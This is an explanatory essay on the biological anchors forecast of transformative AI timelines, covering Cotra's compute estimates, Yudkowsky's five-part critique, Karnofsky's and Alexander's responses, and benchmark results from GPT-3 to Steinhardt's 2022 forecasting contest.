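# How the authors of the biological anchors forecast shortened their AI timelines after 2021, and whether this conceded MIRI's critique

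## The 2020 forecast and how it arrived at about 2050

The biological anchors forecast is a 2020 estimate of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train such an AI by comparing it with the computation done by human brains and over the course of evolution, then worked out when somebody could afford that much. Her median, the year by which she gave a 50% chance that such an AI would exist, was about 2050.

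In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the method and said that its dates were too late. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and she has shortened it since. Whether these revisions conceded his critique depends a good deal on what the original forecast assumed and which of those assumptions later failed.

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to write the report, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She released it in September 2020 with a forum post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). According to its opening note, the report does not represent the foundation's institutional view. It stayed a draft, and Cotra later said she had left it unfinished because she was sick of working on it and because some people she respected worried that a polished version would draw more investment into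 AI. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, explained the report to general readers on his blog and defended it against Yudkowsky. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he called the method "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, meaning the largest influence apart from his trust in other people's judgement.

### What the forecast was about

Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in a post of 6 May 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) paraphrases his definition as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. Cotra made this measurable, describing in Daniel Filan's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so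 that it doubles about every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

That definition doesn't specify what the software looks like, so its cost is hard to estimate. Cotra therefore considered a single trained model, general enough that many copies of it working across the economy would have the required effect. She pictured something close to a remote worker, perhaps a little less capable than a human overall. She estimated when the computation to train that model would become affordable, and used this date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She knew the date could be too late, since a collection of specialised systems might transform the economy before anyone trained the single model. It could also be too early, since suitable training data and environments might still be missing when the computation became affordable.

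In the 2016 post, Karnofsky had already put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Cotra told Filan that the foundation had been betting on something like this estimate since then, and that its most important question was whether there was a plausible case for transformative AI in the next 10 to 20 years. If she had found no plausible case for it within the next 30 years, she said, the foundation would have leaned towards slower work, such as programmes for high school students, and would have talked much less about AI.

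### Required and affordable computation

In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the brain's computing power and predicted when a machine that powerful would be cheap, usually between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early because they left out the work of finding a program to run on the machine, which modern machine learning does through training.

Her report puts a price on the search. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

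$$\frac{\text{training compute required with 2020 methods}}{\text{savings from later algorithmic progress}} \;\leq\; \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar}$$

Algorithmic progress here means better methods that reach the same performance with less computation. The right-hand side describes the largest single training project in the world. Most of the report is about the top left term, which is also the source of most of its uncertainty. Cotra's probability distribution for that term spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

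### Brain size and effective horizon length

Three of her six anchors start from the size of the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at the foundation, had estimated that the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He reasoned that each of its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per second. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which would slightly reduce the computation needed, but human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. If such a model resembled the largest networks of 2020, it would have about 3×10¹⁴ adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

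Training a network means showing it examples and adjusting the parameters after each one. Bigger networks need more examples, and Cotra estimated how many largely from measurements on language models. She could not use existing systems to determine how much computation each example would take. That depends on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much time, in the model's own experience, must pass before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about a second. A program that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and gets feedback only when it wins or loses has a horizon of up to ten minutes. A student who works on a hard problem for an hour before looking up the answer has a horizon of an hour. For natural selection, where the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, the horizon can be years.

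In Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, training compute is the product of these quantities:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model does per second of its experience, *H* is the horizon length in seconds, and *KP^α* is the number of examples, which rises with the number of parameters *P*. Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a human. She gives it 3 billion parameters and a speed of 10¹¹ FLOP per second, between a bee's brain and a mouse's. With *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it needs about 65 billion examples. Each example lasts an hour, since a person takes hours to learn a game. The total is about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. If feedback came every second, the same model would cost 3,600 times less, well under $100,000.

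The horizon therefore matters a great deal, and Cotra named it as her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued for a long one because a model that transformed the economy would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the standard training algorithm was far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a human in nearly any job. Researchers would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, and evolution had taken whole generations to separate good learners from slightly worse ones. That points to a horizon of months or years per example.

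She also listed ways around the problem. People can reward steps that tend to lead to good results later, as parents do with homework. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or skills from short tasks might carry over to long ones. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next would take up most of the training computation, and that everything else would add little. She began the project with more sympathy for the long-horizon view and ended it "very uncertain", so she split the range of horizon lengths into three hypotheses: short (a second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (about nine hours to 32 years).

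### The six anchors and their weights

The other three anchors reach a figure for training compute by different routes, and each hypothesis got a probability of being the right one.

| Hypothesis | What it is based on | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | about 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, typical horizon of half a minute | about 10³¹ | 20% |
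| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, typical horizon of nine hours | about 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, typical horizon of a year | about 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. She assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century, though in the timeline calculation she reduced the 10% to 3% by 2100.

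The lifetime anchor is the simplest, and Cotra trusted it least. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, because machine learning systems need far more experience than people do and because human artefacts take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She also reasoned that if a few million dollars' worth of computation could produce transformative AI, some company would presumably have done it already, or at least be earning a great deal from something close to it. She therefore gave no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and discounted everything up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one.

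People who expected AI within a few years disliked that step, which did make the forecast dates later. Cotra told Filan that without her belief in roughly efficient markets and fairly gradual progress, her timelines would probably have been at least five years shorter, and perhaps ten.

At the other end, the evolution anchor multiplies the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems by the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per second performed by all the animals alive at a time, most of them tiny. Karnofsky considered this very conservative, since machine learning improves a model far faster than blind selection does. The genome anchor also assumes the long horizons of evolution, but it assumes that what must be learned is as compact as DNA. Cotra doubted this anchor, partly because it implied that a model that learns new games quickly would have cost only a couple of million dollars to train, and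 nobody had produced one.

Cotra told Filan that the weighting was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Nearly all the criticism she had received by May 2021 concerned the weights. Some readers thought the amount of computation in the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought it would take as much as evolution had used. Half a year later, Yudkowsky objected instead to treating such quantities as evidence at all. As a check, Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight and found that the median hardly moved, although the probabilities for the next five and ten years did.

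### Spending, hardware and algorithms

The training run that most concerned Cotra was unaffordable with 2020 methods and prices. Karnofsky's 2021 summary for lay readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, estimated that training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months would cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Three trends had to make such a run affordable.

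*Hardware.* Cotra forecast that the computation a dollar buys would double about every two and a half years. It had grown by twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and she guessed it would grow by another six over the next 80.

The forecast put spending on the largest project at about $1 billion by 2025, doubling every two and a half years after that until it reached 1% of the richest economy's GDP, roughly a trillion dollars, in about 2050. Critics told Cotra that these estimates were too high, and also that they were too low.

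In the forecast, algorithmic progress halved the required computation every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The hypotheses that required less computation had slower rates and the least room for improvement, on the assumption that their methods were already closer to the best possible. The lifetime requirement, for instance, halved every 3.5 years and could fall by a factor of 100 at most.

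Algorithmic progress was the component Cotra had studied least. She relied mainly on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition and an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress toward a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a fixed image test but cannot yet measure how far they are from such a model. It might also need advances on several separate problems. She told Filan that her estimate of algorithmic progress was probably the worst of her three, and that she had basically made up the points at which progress would level off. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the rates she assumed turned out to be too slow.

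During the interview, Cotra changed numbers in her spreadsheet and read out the results. With no algorithmic progress, the chance of affordable transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. If spending doubled every year, the chance was 25%. Starting spending at $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the chance within five years from 3% to 10%.

A rough calculation shows why the forecast lands near mid-century. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, which Cotra thought a little optimistic, then at her growth rate it buys nearly 2×10²⁰ by 2047. Under her spending assumptions, the budget that year is about $450 billion, enough for some 8×10³¹ FLOP. If the medium-horizon requirement halves every three years, it has fallen from 3×10³⁴ to about 6×10³¹ FLOP by then, and the training run is just affordable. The same calculation for the short-horizon requirement gives a date around 2037.

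The three hypotheses that require the least compute have 35% of the total weight, so the 50% mark falls within the medium-horizon hypothesis, and the median depends largely on when that hypothesis's training run becomes affordable. A forecaster who moved enough weight from medium to short horizons would therefore get a median about a decade earlier without changing any other input.

### The results

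In Alexander's summary, the calculation gave a 10% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's assumptions with those of participants in a forecasting tournament, puts the chance by 2050 at about 46%.

Cotra's personal median was 2050. She told Filan that the model "actually says 2053" and that she had rounded it. The difference is trivial, but she did not think the model's output was right for every date. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that she thought it overstated the probability for 2030. She thought it was too conservative for dates more than 50 years away. She was most confident in the middle of the distribution, although the foundation's decisions depended more on the early years.

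In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky estimated the chance of AI that can automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His definition differs slightly from Cotra's and sets no rate of economic growth. He drew on several reports and an expert survey as well as on Cotra's work, and his median was ten years later than hers. His figure for 2036 was essentially unchanged from 2016.

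Karnofsky did not regard any of this as precise. In a follow-up for sceptics, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method was useful for setting limits on plausible dates. Before Yudkowsky's critique came out, he had already written in the lay summary that the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, and that its treatment of horizon length was "definitely erring in a conservative direction". Some of the technical reviewers had told the foundation the same. He still kept his estimates close to Cotra's because he preferred to be cautious with claims of this size.

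## Yudkowsky's critique of December 2021 and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", is an imaginary conversation of about 20,000 words. Yudkowsky argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, an anonymous internet user in 2006, and a character representing Open Philanthropy in 2020. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a human, rather than using Cotra's economic definition.

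The conversation contains five claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest:

1. The computation that brains or evolution used says almost nothing about what AI needs, because AI will use resources differently.
2. New methods will arrive and make the calculation irrelevant.
3. Nobody can know the arrival date until shortly before the event.
4. Forecasts of this kind land about thirty years away whatever the evidence.
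5. If pressed for a direction, Cotra's dates are too late.

### Claim 1: AI will use resources differently

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood best, and got about 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that the best supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Several had already passed it by the early 2000s, and human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's objection to Kurzweil applies here too: Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to produce one. In the dialogue, the internet user of 2006 makes this kind of correction by adding up the operations that all brains performed over evolutionary history. He gets about 10⁴³ and concludes that AGI is a long way off.

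Yudkowsky thinks the correction leaves the real mistake in place, which is to infer what one process needs from what a very different process used. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see why that would be silly because they know a little about how neurons and transistors consume power. They don't know how brains turn computation into intelligence, or how the first AGI will do it, and Yudkowsky argues that only this ignorance makes comparing computation seem more reasonable. In his view, Cotra's report repeats the mistake with network parameters and training runs in place of brain operations and evolution.

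Yudkowsky says a forecaster would need to know three things: how much hardware is available each year, how knowledge about building minds grows, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He argues that because available hardware rises and required hardware falls, there must eventually be enough hardware for AGI. A forecaster can therefore predict that AGI will come, but not when.

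Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue that Moravec had not really predicted AGI for 2010. Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast for somewhere between those dates. Moravec's own account, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), supports the later one. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 trillion operations per second and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. He also pointed out that the supercomputers that had passed his original figure were not available for work on robots. Moravec's record is therefore weaker evidence against biological forecasts than Yudkowsky makes it, though Yudkowsky's argument about watts doesn't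 depend on it.

### Claim 2: new methods will make the calculation irrelevant

Cotra's model allowed for better methods by assuming that the computation required would fall steadily. Yudkowsky replies that a steady rate describes the past badly. If the computation required had halved every two to three years, methods would have become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using only 2006 methods should then be able to match any 2021 AI result with fifty times the computation.

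He finds this absurd. In 2006, researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The leading 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Its makers did this because nobody had a standard way to get a better answer by putting far more computation into one model, so extra hardware would have helped them very little.

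Yudkowsky expects more changes of this size, because researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route and will not wait thirty years for an expensive one to become affordable. He argues that if AGI comes in 2040, it will come by a method Cotra doesn't know about, and that if it comes in 2025, it may come by a known method but her dates will have been wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander found that no such unknown method had appeared by 2026 but that this either-or reasoning was "basically on the mark".

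Cotra answered the point about 2006 in the comments on the essay. Her estimate of the computation required in a given year assumes a large team of good researchers with two to five years to work and as much money as the task takes. Such a team would have time to invent new methods. She thought it could have matched GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, several years early with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios. This makes her assumption more reasonable than the version Yudkowsky attacked, but also very hard to test, because we can't observe what such a team would have achieved in 2006.

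Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that hardware probably accounted for more of the progress in AI because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few. He also thought that much software progress depended on hardware, because researchers need computation for their experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned whether any reasonable amount of hardware would let old-fashioned game search match AlphaGo or a 1960s-style chatbot match GPT-3.

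Mark Xu suggested that more computation improves each method only within a certain range, and that researchers find a new method when the old one stops improving. Overall progress could then be smooth even though each method stalls. Kosoy still found it suspicious that one smooth relation should hold across very different algorithms.

Christiano's chess figures suggest that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the actual winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand, so hardware matters more on that measure. But software matters more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs cannot reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware. Cotra's question resembles this second case, since she asked what it would take to reach an unprecedented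 level of performance with the methods of 2020. The chess results therefore support Yudkowsky's second claim more than the 1995 comparison alone suggests.

### Claim 3: nobody can know the date in advance

People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but, according to Yudkowsky, not when they would arrive. He says that two years before each event, some people were still saying it was fifty years away. He makes an exception for a few people at the frontier of a field who know something the rest of the world doesn't. He advises everyone else to have a plan that works with two years' warning or less.

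Cotra's wide range of dates does not satisfy Yudkowsky. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out the year of destruction, because nobody knows today's minimum. Five different guesses at that number, each with a generous margin of error, would not help. He thinks the proper response to so much uncertainty was to discard the model, and that a long report full of alternative calculations only gives it more authority. He adds that a model that can produce a figure like 2050 should also produce some bold predictions about the next few years.

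### Claim 4: the answer is always thirty years

The fourth claim rests on "Platt's law", Charles Platt's observation in the 1980s that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was 2050. Yudkowsky suspects that loosely constrained inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, let a forecaster reach whatever date sounds reasonable.

Alexander had noticed something similar in *Biological Anchors*, where he remarks that four of Cotra's six anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050, even though their estimates of required computation differ by seventeen orders of magnitude. He then replaced many of her inputs with his own, giving more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to long horizons, and assuming lower spending, slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He writes that an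 optimist would conclude that different methods are converging on the truth, while a pessimist would suspect that everyone is fudging.

The statistical evidence for Platt's law is thin. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on both the essay and Karnofsky's reply, fitted a line to a collection of past predictions. The line implied that a forecast made in 2020 would give a date more than thirty years away. When he removed all predictions of dates after 2100, a step he called arbitrary, the fit to Platt's law improved and the median forecast was 25 years away. Moravec and Kurzweil had each predicted a date 22 years ahead.

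Yudkowsky also gives the Open Philanthropy character a good answer. Cotra's method would have pointed to about 2050 even if someone had used it in earlier years, whereas Platt's law implies that the forecast date should move a year later every year. Yudkowsky replies only that people keep trying this and that it never works. The Platt's law claim is the least supported of the five, and Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who defended the essay at length in the comments, thought the rest of the argument didn't need it.

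### Claim 5, and how it fits with claim 3

Yudkowsky argues that the dates are too late because knowledge mostly accumulates, so the computation needed to build an AGI by the best known method tends to fall. For readers who insist on biological figures, he suggests a scale that runs from all the computation of evolution down to the computation of a single brain. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer would have had to breed programs in a huge evolutionary tournament. By 2020, researchers could train a network by gradient descent, which means adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its errors. By Cotra's estimates, this takes about ten orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did. Yudkowsky expects the requirement to keep falling, though he admits that from his own point of view this is "nothing but a clever argument".

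If Cotra's number is uninformative about when AGI will arrive, it is hard to see how anyone can know that it is too high. Yudkowsky has the Open Philanthropy character raise this objection and ask him to choose between two positions. If Cotra's route would work with roughly the computation she estimated, her dates are informative as a soft upper bound, meaning that AGI will probably arrive by then and perhaps earlier by a route that needs less computation. If her route might fail, AGI could take longer than she thinks, and nobody can say in advance that her dates are too late.

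Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and revises his earlier opinion, splitting it into two separate claims. He says that the biological estimate, on its own terms, gives very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that Cotra's distribution looks too long under his own model.

This revision removes the contradiction. A person can believe that nobody can calculate the date and still have a rough sense that it will be early, just as someone can doubt that a shaky business will last thirty years without knowing when it will fail. But claim 5 now rests on a model that Yudkowsky mostly keeps to himself. He acknowledges that his behaviour implies a median "well before 2050" but declines to name a year, although he had named some when he was younger. The revision also separates the date from the method, so Cotra could later shorten her timelines, and thus move towards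 claim 5, without accepting anything he had said about biological anchors.

Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty is not in itself a reason to choose a later date. In a long exchange with him, a character called Humbali says that anyone unsure of a short timeline should, out of modesty, move towards Cotra's wider distribution. Yudkowsky answers that on this reasoning the most modest forecast might have a median 50,000 years away. That forecast would imply about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which is not a modest claim.

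### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied on 23 December 2021. He thought most of the critique addressed assumptions Cotra had not made, in particular that today's methods will be the ones that produce transformative AI. He quoted her statement in the report that by the time one route becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A new method would bring the date forward, but the calculation would still show roughly how late transformative AI could arrive.

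He had made the same case before the critique appeared. In his piece on bounding, Karnofsky agreed that transformative AI would probably not come from one giant training run on very long tasks. He also agreed that a breakthrough could bring it much sooner and that missing training data could delay it. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, and so aims at a best guess. Cotra's calculation leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. He used it to judge which probabilities a person could sensibly defend:

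| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would translate that as a 60–65% chance, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof. Humbali also argues from doubt to a later date, though more crudely.

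Karnofsky answered the comparison with watts by arguing that AI systems had improved fairly steadily as they used more computation. They had begun to show insect-like abilities at around the computation of an insect brain, he said, and had started to succeed at vision and speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. If the same had been true of electrical power, and no better measure had been available, he would have wanted a forecast based on power. This is a reasonable answer to claim 1 because it replaces an analogy with an observed pattern, though the forecast still relied on that pattern continuing far beyond the systems of 2021.

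Karnofsky partly disagreed about new methods. He accepted that they might well come, but saw no reason to be confident that one would replace deep learning by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. He thought the field might have changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

Karnofsky replied to the point about Platt's law that his own median was forty years away, and that he knew people who had used the same report to arrive at fifteen years or less. He also thought Moravec had done rather well, because if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 would be impressively close for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

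Karnofsky objected much less to claim 5. He wrote that people who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors would find no argument in the report for changing their minds. His case against shorter timelines rested mostly on the burden of proof and the lack of strong arguments for them.

One weakness in the defence is that Cotra did not treat her result purely as a limit. Her report calls it a "rough central estimate", because she thought the obstacles she had left out might cancel out the easier routes she had also left out. Her own median stayed close to it, so Yudkowsky was entitled to criticise it as a best guess.

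### Did the reply meet the point?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had already answered the idea of a soft upper bound. The bound holds only if the route it describes can work, and Yudkowsky thought it probably couldn't. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a human brain, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level".

Karnofsky noticed this passage and took the opposite view. He thought that something close to this architecture, though not necessarily that exact one, would probably succeed given enough computation and several decades of further work. Neither man had a proof, so their disagreement about the bound depended on the factual question of how far language models would improve as they grew.

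Shimi thought Karnofsky's reply had missed the main point. He argued that evolution and human research search for intelligence in very different ways, and that Karnofsky was taking for granted the assumption Yudkowsky had questioned, that research would need no more computation than evolution did. Shimi accepted that a full re-run of evolution would set some upper limit on the computation needed, but thought the number too large to be useful. Karnofsky answered that evolution played only a small part in the report, and that even the evolution anchor implied roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. He said that showing two processes to be very different does not refute a guess that the second will need no more computation than the first. Shimi was unpersuaded and said that the report needed many assumptions to reach a weak conclusion.

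Another commenter argued that the two searches are connected because AI researchers partly copy the brain. He thought Yudkowsky's better point was that Cotra relied too heavily on larger versions of existing models. A third, posting as greghb, raised a problem that Yudkowsky had barely discussed: GPT-3 could learn from the huge supply of written text, but nobody knew what data would be enough to train an AGI. If correct, this objection would mean that Cotra's dates were too early, and Karnofsky found it stronger than the ones in the essay.

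### Alexander's assessment

Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* in February 2022. He reports that the comments on Yudkowsky's essay were "pretty negative", even though they appeared on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had founded. He found claims 1 and 2 the most persuasive, but thought they mainly made Cotra's forecast more uncertain. Claim 5 was harder to support, because Moravec had erred by expecting AI too soon, and a new method might need more computation than the old one, as deep learning had.

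Alexander had two reasons not to dismiss the report. Christiano had compared natural objects with their human-made equivalents and found that the natural ones usually performed better by a few orders of magnitude, a gap that a forecaster can add to the margin of error. Alexander also liked Shulman's idea that new methods turn up once the hardware is ready for them. He therefore joked that he was honouring Cotra by not making "an update of literally zero" on reading her work.

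In practice, Alexander hardly changed his forecast. Cotra's date fell between two that he already used, one in the 2040s from the prediction site Metaculus and a median in the 2060s from a survey of AI experts. He compared Yudkowsky's view to a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it, and he couldn't adjust his forecast towards it because Yudkowsky had not given a probability distribution.

### What acceptance would look like

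Each claim, if Cotra or Karnofsky came to accept it, would show up differently in their later forecasts.

| Claim | What an author who accepted it would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Different use of resources | Drop the figures for brains and evolution, and not merely change the weights among them |
| 2. New methods | Expect AI to come from some unknown method, and care little about the price of scaling up present models |
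| 3. Unknowable date | Stop giving a median, or attach little importance to it, and plan for two years' warning or less |
| 4. Always thirty years | Distrust a date that sounds reasonable, and check whether it recedes as time passes |
| 5. Dates too late | Move the dates earlier |

An earlier median is therefore evidence of agreement only with claim 5. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in the discussion of the essay, already accepted claim 5 but rejected claim 1. He thought that Cotra's dates were too late but that her framework was the best available. When he used it, he replaced her six anchors with his own distribution for the computation required, which the anchors had informed but did not determine.

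Whether a shorter timeline concedes Yudkowsky's critique also depends on the author's reasons for it. An author who shortened their timeline because researchers were finding more efficient methods faster than expected would be following his argument about the growth of knowledge. Language models' continued improvement as they grew could also lead an author to an earlier date, but it is evidence against his guess that those models would stall soon after GPT-3.

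## What language models showed between 2020 and mid-2022

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had disagreed about how far language models would improve as they grew. When Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, she had two more years of results to judge by. Some surprised professional forecasters, and one changed a scaling law that her 2020 calculation relied on.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives its training compute as about 3×10²³ FLOP. By Carlsmith's estimate, a human brain performs roughly three times that much computation by age 32. The median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor is about 30 million times GPT-3's training compute.

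Before GPT-3, researchers usually fitted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the model's prompt and left its parameters unchanged. GPT-3 then added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so memorisation explains little of the result. They also asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

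For forecasting, the smoothness of the improvement mattered more than any single score. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a regular curve as training compute rises. GPT-3 extended the curve by two orders of magnitude with hardly any deviation. Participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and more text, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, the essayist Gwern mocked how quickly opinion then changed, writing that within a year and a half people were treating the benefits of scale as "boringly obvious".

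GPT-3 had weaknesses too. It could not spell a word backwards, and it did badly at comparing two sentences. Brown and colleagues expected that training purely on text prediction would eventually reach its limits, and suggested adding human feedback or images.

Cotra knew all this when she released her report. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and used GPT-3 as a reference point. She had also commented on drafts of the scaling-law paper and is thanked in its acknowledgements. Because GPT-3 was one of her inputs, it can't test her forecast. Later models could test it, but the largest training run listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, for Google's PaLM in 2022, used only about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. An increase that small is also a weak test of Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would stop improving soon after GPT-3, though the results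 gave his guess no support.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The best evidence on whether this progress was surprising comes from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. He ran it on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. About 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their central guesses. He reported the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

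| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems with free-form answers | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

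The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The MATH result was the bigger surprise. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%, and the forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Progress was therefore about three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast aggressive, and had doubted that his own range for 2025 would reach 50%.

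Steinhardt took seriously the possibility that the contest had produced poor forecasts. The forecasters may have lacked skill, the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he had evidence against this explanation. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on its width. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest, commented that a better interface might well have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

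Another commenter thought the forecasters should have been less certain to begin with. Researchers had barely tried to solve MATH by mid-2021, and scores on a new benchmark can jump once researchers start working on it. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The criticism is fair, and it means the forecasters were surprised partly because they treated a neglected benchmark as a hard one.

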